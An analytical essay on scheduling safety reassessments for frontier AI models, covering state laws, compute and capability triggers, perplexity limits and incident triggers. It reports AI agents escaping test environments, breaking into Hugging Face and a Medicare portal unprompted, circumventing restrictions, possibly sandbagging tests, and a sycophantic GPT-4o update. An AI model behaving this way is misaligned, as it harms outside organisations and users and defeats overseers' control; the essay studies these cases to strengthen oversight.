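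In the United States, only California's law is in force so far. Its first yearly framework reviews are due around the end of 2026. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on critical safety incidents. The report will combine and anonymise the cases, so it may not show which developers reported late.

The state laws could also lose force before there is much evidence of how they work in practice. According to IAPP, a White House executive order seeks to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

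### What California wants to add

On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations that go well beyond SB 53 (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent safety testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". Companies would also report more kinds of incidents and keep a verified way to shut their models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Most of these recommendations would presumably need new legislation.

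The main change to review schedules would be added checks during training, before a model is ready to launch. Wider incident reporting would also address SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The governor's office cited dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Many of those may not have met the current definition.

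The shutdown power would give the state an authority that nuclear regulators already have. It would probably be easier to use than it was at Davis-Besse if the law listed in advance an overdue or failed reassessment as a reason for a shutdown.

### Is a yearly duty worth having?

A fixed yearly duty is easy to enforce because an official can see that a review is missing without understanding the model. Proving that a developer wrongly classified a change as immaterial, by contrast, takes expertise and access. A yearly review is also due whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, and the resulting documents give outsiders a record they can compare from year to year. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence for future policy.

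The same work describes a dilemma: AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while late ones leave people exposed to serious risks. This is a reason for caution about fixing numbers in a statute, since a legislature that picks 12 months today may not return to the question for years. New York can add reporting requirements by regulation, which partly addresses the problem. California has its Department of Technology recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of which models and companies the law covers.

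A legal minimum can also lead a developer to relax a stricter voluntary schedule, as may have happened with Microsoft's six-monthly framework discussions. The laws could prevent some of this by requiring developers to justify any decision to lengthen a review interval. SB 53 arguably does this already if the change counts as material.

A year also looks long when several models depend on one framework. Take the costs from the earlier example, in which a review costs $2 million and a year of exposure does $64 million of harm. If four models rely on the same framework, and an error in it does that much harm through each of them, h is 256. Under the square-root rule, a one-year interval is then the cheapest choice only if

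L = 2c/(hT²) = 4/256 = 1/64

In other words, a yearly review would be the right interval only if serious errors that nothing else reveals arose in the framework about once every 64 years. Frontier developers have had frameworks only since 2023, and several have already replaced the triggers in them. Not every replacement corrected an error, and the harm figure is invented, but the calculation suggests that a yearly review is too infrequent unless the event triggers catch nearly all serious errors.

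Common deadlines could also create the kind of "hump" in workload that British chemical inspectors feared. In 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to have an independent auditor with access to experts in frontier model safety. Illinois could ease the pressure by spreading the audit dates across the year.

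## Can growth in computing power or capability set the schedule?

The state laws require a developer to conduct a review every twelve months, however much its models have improved. A developer can instead redo its safety argument each time its models advance by a set amount. This requires a measure of progress that rises when the danger does.

### How to measure effective compute

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second and the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ in ninety days. A developer has to book the chips in advance, so it knows roughly when its compute will have quadrupled and can plan a reassessment for that date. The figure is also hard to dispute, and a model can't lower it by doing badly on purpose, as it might lower a test score.

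Effective compute adjusts this figure for better algorithms. If this year's methods reach the same capability with a sixth of the computation last year's needed, a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations counts as 1.8 × 10²⁶ in last year's terms.

The adjustment is the hard part. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combined about 40 benchmarks (standard tests) and 200 models on a single scale. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, which in its usual form is

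score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model far below a benchmark's difficulty scores near zero and one far above it scores near 100%, so each benchmark can rank only the models in between. Overlapping benchmarks cover the whole range. Ho and colleagues then compared capability with training compute to separate the effect of more computation from that of better software. They found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

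This estimate treats capability as one number and has the same weaknesses as the benchmarks, which developers can train for. It also requires compute figures that most companies keep secret. In December 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Extending the calculation to 2026 with those overestimates would attribute to compute some gains that came from algorithms. Adjusting for algorithms makes compute a better measure of progress but gives people more to dispute.

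### How long does a fourfold gain take?

If effective compute grows g-fold a year, a k-fold gain takes

ln k / ln g years

The table applies this to the twofold, fourfold and sixfold triggers that developers once used, with illustrative growth rates. The sixfold growth rate is Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, with no increase in compute. The eighteenfold rate assumes the developer also triples its training compute every year. Doubling the speed of progress squares g, so eighteenfold growth becomes 324-fold.

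| Gain that triggers a reassessment | Sixfold growth a year | Eighteenfold | 324-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4.6 months | 2.9 months | 1.4 months |
| Fourfold | 9.3 months | 5.8 months | 2.9 months |
| Sixfold | 12 months | 7.4 months | 3.7 months |

The pace of capability progress could realistically double. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A trigger based on effective compute adapts to such a change automatically, whereas a fixed interval stays the same until somebody shortens it. But if a reassessment takes three months and the trigger occurs every 2.9 months, the next reassessment is due before the previous one is finished.

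Leaving out algorithmic progress causes a much larger error than misjudging the growth rate. If a developer tripled its compute every year and counted only hardware, it would take fifteen months to record a fourfold gain, and by then its effective compute would have grown 38-fold. If its training runs stayed the same size, it would never reach the trigger.

Laws that use a fixed compute threshold have this problem too. The California and New York rules start at 10²⁶ operations, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less, including some that advanced the frontier. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the very largest models may have used more, since the claim is only about "most" models. IT之家 reported that Anthropic has recommended since June that the threshold for large developers be lowered to 10²⁵.

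If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a tenth in ln 10/ln 6 years, or about fifteen months. California passed its law roughly that long ago. Lowering the law's threshold to 10²⁵ operations would therefore restore about the coverage that lawmakers originally chose, but the threshold would need lowering again by early 2028.

### Counting capability instead

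METR's "time horizon" measures capability more directly. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that on METR's largely software tasks this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Over m months it therefore grows by a factor of

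2^(m/3.6)

At this rate, the length of tasks a model can manage would grow about tenfold between yearly reviews, 3.2-fold in six months and 1.8-fold in three months. If a developer's best model could manage three-hour tasks at one yearly review, its successor could manage thirty-hour tasks at the next.

The pace has also increased. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The latest figure is about 110. A doubling time of 210 days meant 3.3-fold growth between yearly reviews. At 110 days, the same growth takes just over six months. Epoch AI, a research group, found that its own capability index has also grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. It links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before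 answering.

A tenfold longer horizon doesn't mean ten times the danger. METR measures the horizon at a 50% success rate, but an attacker who can easily retry may need a much lower rate. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Such an attacker may therefore find a model useful for tasks well beyond its reported horizon.

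Progress is also uneven across tasks. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because reinforcement learning works best there. Breaking into a network is such a task, since a computer can check whether the model got in. Hacking skill could therefore rise faster than a general capability index, and a developer that schedules reviews by the index could redo its safety argument too late. The developer of the software-writing model in the example should set an increment for the break-in exercises as well as for general capability.

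Better tools and more inference compute can improve a model's performance and make an old score out of date, but training compute doesn't measure these gains. The developer could rerun the exercises whenever it changes the tools, using the same set-up that customers or its own staff get.

If a model recognises a test and holds back, the capability trigger doesn't go off. This is a good reason to keep a compute trigger as a backup, even though compute is a worse guide to what a model can do.

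### The dispute over perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should instead compare models by their perplexity after pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value is better. At each step, the model assigns a probability p to the piece of text that actually comes next. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to that loss. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

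Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Eight days after that proposal, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want safeguards in place before each step up. Limits like these are capability triggers that also stop further progress until the developer can show that it is ready.

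Perplexity has advantages for setting the schedule. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, lists several that Pachocki gave. Perplexity summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, it doesn't hit a ceiling as easily as benchmark scores, and developers can measure it before the riskier reinforcement learning begins. It may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for.

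OpenAI's models went from a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. A review triggered by each 0.03 fall in loss would have come about every sixteen months at the old rate and would come every ten weeks at the new one. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732, and at the new rate the company would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later.

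But capability rose quickly while the loss barely moved. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
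| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A developer that reassessed at every fall of 0.03 would not have reassessed between GPT-4o and o3, despite a gain of 22 points. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly concludes from OpenAI's graph that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all the progress therefore came from training after pretraining.

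In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) quotes Kaplan's explanation that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A developer whose safety argument relies on the model lacking a dangerous skill needs an upper bound. So although a falling loss is a good reason to reassess, steady loss doesn't justify skipping a reassessment.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much progress is not reflected in perplexity. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. About half of the progress (range 35% to 75%) therefore happened without any improvement in perplexity. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a limit made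 those companies concentrate on other kinds of training.

Kaplan also argued that developers could easily game the measure. According to 机器之心, they could change how they finish pretraining, or train partly for a different goal, so that the loss looks worse but the finished product is just as good. They would lose little by doing this, because customers don't pay for low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch anything so obvious, though subtler cases might be hard even to define.

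Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. This evidence is slim because it covers only four models, and 机器之心 reported that the best-behaved one was also the most aware of being tested.

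These objections are stronger against a limit than against a trigger for reassessment. A limit can stop a developer's pretraining altogether, which gives the developer a strong incentive to get around it, whereas a trigger only requires a review. A trigger based on loss also doesn't have to catch everything if other triggers cover what it misses. Larsen and colleagues think even a limit based on perplexity would do more good than harm, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. They would add restrictions on algorithmic research, because a company could otherwise build up unused improvements and catch up very quickly once the limit was lifted.

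Kaplan is willing to work on shared measures. The alternative, as Faisal summarised it, combines a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results on unreleased models. The capability score would have detected the jump from GPT-4o to o3, but it would still depend on the model performing at its full ability in the tests, which is a good reason to track loss as well.

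Reviews tied to a capability score can also come due quickly. Ivanov gives Epoch's trend for the frontier as 16.6 points a year, so a trigger set at every ten points would prompt a review about every seven months. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic's unreleased models rose from 175.8 in August 2026 to 186.3 in November on the company's own version of the index, a gain of just over ten points in about three months. The two versions aren't strictly comparable.

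### Setting an alarm below the dangerous level

Early-warning thresholds, such as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, trigger a reassessment before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. They have to be set far enough below that level to give the developer time to respond.

Growth rates show how wide the gap must be. Suppose the dangerous level is a time horizon of D hours on hacking tasks, the horizon doubles every d months, the developer tests every τ months, and a full reassessment with any new safeguards takes r months. In the worst case, a model passes the threshold the day after a test. Nobody notices for τ months, and the response takes another r. The threshold A must therefore be no higher than

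A = D / 2^((τ + r)/d)

Take a dangerous level of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, with a three-month response and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Time between tests | Highest safe alert threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 74 hours |
| 3 months | 50 hours |
| 6 months | 28 hours |
| 12 months | 9 hours |

The 160-hour figure is invented, and hacking may not follow METR's general trend. But the table shows that a developer that tests less often needs a lower threshold. METR found that the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer, harder software tasks. If their hacking horizon were the same, a developer that tested every six months would be just below its threshold, while one that tested yearly would be far above its threshold and would have to start a full reassessment now. Frequent light checks let a developer set the threshold closer to the level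 that is actually dangerous, so fewer harmless models trigger a full reassessment.

The threshold should be lower if the tests might underestimate the model. If the true horizon could be twice the measured one, every figure in the table halves. The developer should also allow for faster progress. With tests every three months and a threshold of 50 hours, if the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, a model could go from the threshold to the dangerous level between two tests, leaving the developer no time to respond.

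The developer also might not notice the acceleration in time. In simulations, the method used by Ho and colleagues took two to three months to detect a doubling in the speed of progress. In that time, the horizon would grow two- to threefold at the faster pace.

The formula also assumes smooth growth, but capability can rise sharply from one model to the next. Anthropic's November model scored 6.9 points above Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, while the step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was 4.7 points. The gap between a threshold and the dangerous level has to cover the largest plausible step as well as the average growth. Testing partway through training would make the steps between tests smaller. Google doesn't state its testing interval, so outsiders can't use the formula to check whether its thresholds leave a large enough gap.

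A developer can also delay its own use of a model after training. Faisal reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier-advancing model in their own AI research. That would give evaluators time to test the model before it could speed up work on its successor.

Anthropic has acted on a forecast instead of a test result. One of its thresholds concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company declared that it had met this threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, and a forecast can prompt a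 reassessment before any dangerous model exists. But outsiders can't rerun a forecast as they can a test, so a developer that relies on a forecast should publish the growth rate behind it.

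## Are releases and incidents good triggers?

Releases and incidents are attractive triggers because they are usually easier to recognise than capability triggers, which depend on measurements that people can dispute. But a developer can still decide that a release isn't new enough to matter, or fail to notice an incident.

### Reviewing before a release

A release is a convenient time to redo a safety argument because the developer chooses the date and can book testers and outside reviewers in advance. The evidence is also up to date, since testers can examine the model customers will get, with the same filter and tools. The developer can still decide not to release the model at this point. Withdrawing it later is expensive once businesses have built products on it, and impossible if the developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

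Pre-release reviews sometimes delay a launch. OpenAI delayed several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company had not yet met its own safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

A launch date also puts pressure on the people doing the tests. Direct evidence of this is thin, but Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that some companies had published safety reports months after releasing the models. Outsiders can't tell whether those companies finished testing on time and were slow to write up the results, or launched before the assessment was complete. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A competitor's launch could therefore lower the standard for release.

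### GPT-4.1 and the "frontier" label

A developer can also decide that a release doesn't call for a report. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful new models.

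OpenAI reasonably argued that a model is unlikely to add a dangerous skill if the developer has already assessed a stronger one. But GPT-4.1 was not a trivial update. It scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on a software engineering test, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* (2025).

The argument is weaker for safeguards, because a less capable model can be easier to jailbreak. On StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, GPT-4.1 scored 0.23, behind both o3 and the smaller GPT-4o mini. It did much better on jailbreaks written by people, scoring 0.96. These scores cover ordinary refusals and don't show that the release was dangerous, but a safety argument needs this kind of evidence, and the "frontier" label doesn't provide it.

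OpenAI had planned to offer GPT-4.1 only to software developers, but added it to ChatGPT a month later because users asked for it. By then, OpenAI had opened a website with safety scores for its models, including GPT-4.1, which gave the public some of the missing evidence after the developer launch. Platforms have similar freedom under the EU's pre-launch rule, and Anthropic's off-cycle analyses depend on the company's own view of what is "significantly" more capable.

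### Danger before the release

A release trigger doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* made this gap explicit in 2025. It required sufficient safeguards before deployment for models at the "High" capability level, but also required them during development only for models at the "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California and EU rules, covers released models and, "in some cases", those used internally, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

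In 2026 OpenAI's internal models caused several serious incidents. The best known was the Hugging Face breach in July, which began as an internal test of hacking skills. The models escaped an environment that was supposed to cut them off from the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. The model mainly responsible was a research model OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A schedule based on releases would never have required a safety argument for that model.

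### OpenAI's earlier gates

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The table combines this with the guidelines on safety cases for training that OpenAI published in September.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI wants first | Main protection |
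|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no live internet | Structured safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | Tests of the model's behaviour and of whether monitors can catch unsafe actions | The model's own alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), filters and monitoring |
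| Public release | Outside users and their systems | More safety tests, a review of alerts from staff use, and outside testing of the most capable models | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse |

The review before staff use covers a risk that would otherwise go unreviewed. OpenAI describes moving a model out of isolation as a major change in risk, because the model can then act directly on the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Staff use also produces evidence for the release decision that laboratory tests can't.

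However, the reviews between stages would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because it happened in the research stage, before the first review. During that stage, OpenAI relies on isolation, monitoring and the documentation it wants before training continues. Full safety cases are still only a goal for OpenAI, so a training run can presumably continue with less rigorous documentation.

Stage reviews are also event triggers, so they don't recur while a model stays in one stage. Staff could use a model for eight months without a new stage review, even as attackers improve their methods. The company also makes these decisions internally. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, may check them, and a board committee oversees the process. But under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations.

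### What incidents reveal

An incident can disprove a premise that every test supported. OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face breach that isolated environments alone could not contain its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and they were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full hacking ability.

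Smaller failures can be just as informative. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, it misbehaved in ways the existing tests had missed. In one case, it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions so it could post a result on a public website. Earlier models had given up in that situation.

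OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. Replaying known failures is an easy test for safeguards designed around them, so the result is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure. Still, the response came close to the pause, new evidence and fresh decision that an incident trigger should produce.

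If an incident triggers the review, someone may already have been harmed. This is tolerable if small failures come before large ones, but reviewers can't wait for a catastrophe to test a safety argument about catastrophic risk.

Serious incidents are also too rare to set a schedule. If they occur independently at a rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). That chance is 5% when

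r ≈ 3/n

After two years without a serious incident, a developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only incident rates above about 1.5 per year. Even that assumes the developer would have noticed every incident.

### Three months to reach the prime minister

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on skin medicines in Victoria, Australia. When it struggled to find the published figures, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and texts tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

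| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
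| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The longest delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach, which it found only because the Hugging Face incident led it to review billions of past evaluation and training runs. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, whereas the EU code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office. OpenAI notified the agency by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reported that Anthony Albanese called this way of notifying the government "unacceptable". OpenAI replied that it had notified the organisations and was giving them technical information to help with their investigations.

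Because of the delay, OpenAI may also have missed a warning. The Medicare breach came about two weeks before the company began responding to the Hugging Face breach on 5 July. The two agents had different tasks and got in by different routes, so fixing one weakness might not have prevented the other breach. But both agents broke into an outside organisation's systems without being told to. If OpenAI had noticed the Medicare breach in June, it would have had a reason to recheck its assumptions about what its research models might do.

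### What the pauses changed

OpenAI's two pauses are good evidence that incidents can force a reassessment. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company as saying its largest planned run would stay on hold while smaller runs and tests provided more evidence of alignment. The Hugging Face breach was only one of the reasons. Early signs about Astra's cyber capability were another.

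The company also extended monitoring to more of the work in which models use tools, and kept many jobs paused until it had moved them to more secure environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. eWeek put the extra computing cost at 20% during development.

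Another escape tested these changes on 20 September. A research model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Detection took far less than the 54 days in the Medicare case, but one detected escape can't show how many the monitors miss.

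OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It added blocks at two independent layers of the network and decided to restart the model's training from scratch. By November it had a central system, called Control Room, that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The 35 seconds start at the instruction, so OpenAI still depends on a working automatic trigger or a quick human decision.

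The changes after both incidents focused on containment, monitoring and shutdown. That was sensible, but an incident draws attention to the premise that has just failed. A developer could spend months strengthening its network without examining a false premise about, say, biological weapons.

### Learning from near misses and other developers

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Counting near misses gives a developer more warnings, and earlier ones. As an invented example, suppose a false premise leads to an average of one serious incident and thirty near misses every ten years. If the developer notices a third of the near misses, it gets about one warning a year. The method works only if the near misses have the same causes as the serious incidents.

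OpenAI now investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they cause harm. Any employee can propose an incident for public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. When the company introduced its reporting rules in September, it published six cases from the previous six months (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*).

Incidents at other companies can serve the same purpose. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude reached outside systems during security tests because someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. Other developers could check their own test environments for that mistake in a day or so. The EU code already lists serious incidents and near misses involving similar models as possible reasons to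 update a Model Report. To use such an incident, a developer needs to know its cause as well as its outcome. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigations, which gave competitors more information than OpenAI's account alone.

A trigger this wide could overwhelm a safety team. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped test environments. At the $2 million per reassessment used in earlier examples, a full reassessment after each incident would have cost $160 million. Staff might also stop reporting incidents if they expected every report to lead to a full reassessment.

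A better test is whether the event contradicts a premise of the safety argument. Suppose one of the three hundred approved companies in the software-writing example lends its account to a stranger, who uses it for homework. This harms nobody, but the premise that only approved companies have access is false, so the developer should recheck it. If the filter blocks a thousand clumsy requests for attack code, it is working as the argument requires, and a weekly count is enough. The developer can investigate reports with the same cause together and settle most of the rest with a light check.

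Sorting reports by the harm they first describe would be riskier, because early accounts are often incomplete. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials on the Medicare portal, but by October it was saying that the model had obtained some. A developer should therefore reopen a dismissed report if new facts emerge, and have someone outside the product team recheck a sample of dismissed reports.

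## How can many small changes escape every trigger?

Suppose a developer redoes its safety argument whenever effective compute has grown fourfold. It then ships ten updates, each of which raises effective compute 1.15-fold. The combined gain is

1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4.05

so the tenth update should trigger a full reassessment. But if the developer compares each update with the version before it, it sees ten gains of 15% and the trigger never goes off. It wouldn't go off after twenty updates either, when effective compute would have grown sixteenfold.

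The developer can avoid this by comparing every update with the baseline, the version that last had a full reassessment. After nine updates the gain over the baseline is 3.5-fold, and the tenth takes it past fourfold. The baseline should change only when the developer completes another full reassessment. If a light check could change it, the developer would soon be comparing each version only with the one before it again.

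Test scores have the same problem, because small gains are hard to tell apart from random variation. Suppose the baseline model passes 20 of the 200 break-in exercises on an average night, and each update adds one more pass. One extra pass is far smaller than the usual variation of about four passes from night to night, so no single update looks unusual. After ten updates the average is 30, which the baseline model would reach on fewer than one night in fifty. A CUSUM test, which adds up small deviations from the expected score, would catch the trend sooner, but only if the developer doesn't reset that score after each update.

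### Why a fixed baseline isn't enough

Many changes don't register as a gain in compute or test scores. Over four months, the developer of the software-writing model might make these:

- In January it gives the model a longer memory, so that it can keep notes on a project for weeks.
- In February it lets customers connect the model to a command line.
- In March it loosens the filter, which had been blocking too many legitimate requests.
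- In April it lets the approved companies open accounts for their contractors.

None of these changes involves training, so they add no effective compute. Each could also be harmless alone. The team that loosened the filter could reason that only approved companies had access, and the team that opened the contractor accounts could reason that the filter would stop any misuse. Each team relied on a safeguard that another team was weakening. After April, a contractor whom the developer has never checked can point the model at a network for weeks, behind a weaker filter.

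Ten changes can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs. Customers normally get one combination at a time, so the developer has to test that combination rather than all 1,013. It has to test the combination as a whole, with the tools, filter and access that customers have.

Risks can also add up without any interaction. If each update has an independent chance q of making a premise false, the chance that at least one of n updates does so is

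1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each update independently carries a 2% risk, the combined risk after ten updates is about 18%. A manager who would reject an 18% risk in a single decision might accept a 2% risk ten times.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

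OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For such updates, it often tested many minor adjustments separately, combined them into one model and then evaluated the result. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One of them rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believed the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

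OpenAI did test the combined model. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users. None of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, so comparing the model with an older baseline would not have helped much.

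The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and had recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, and said this mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. If changing a few lines of instructions can remove much of a behaviour problem, a careless change of the same size could presumably cause one. A trigger based on training compute wouldn't detect either change.

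OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and hadn't announced it proactively. Afterwards it promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, and concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". That is a good rule for deciding what to announce, but doing a full reassessment for every launch would be far too much work for a developer that ships updates every week.

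### How a "minor modification" grew on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software on Boeing's 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It did so repeatedly before the crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

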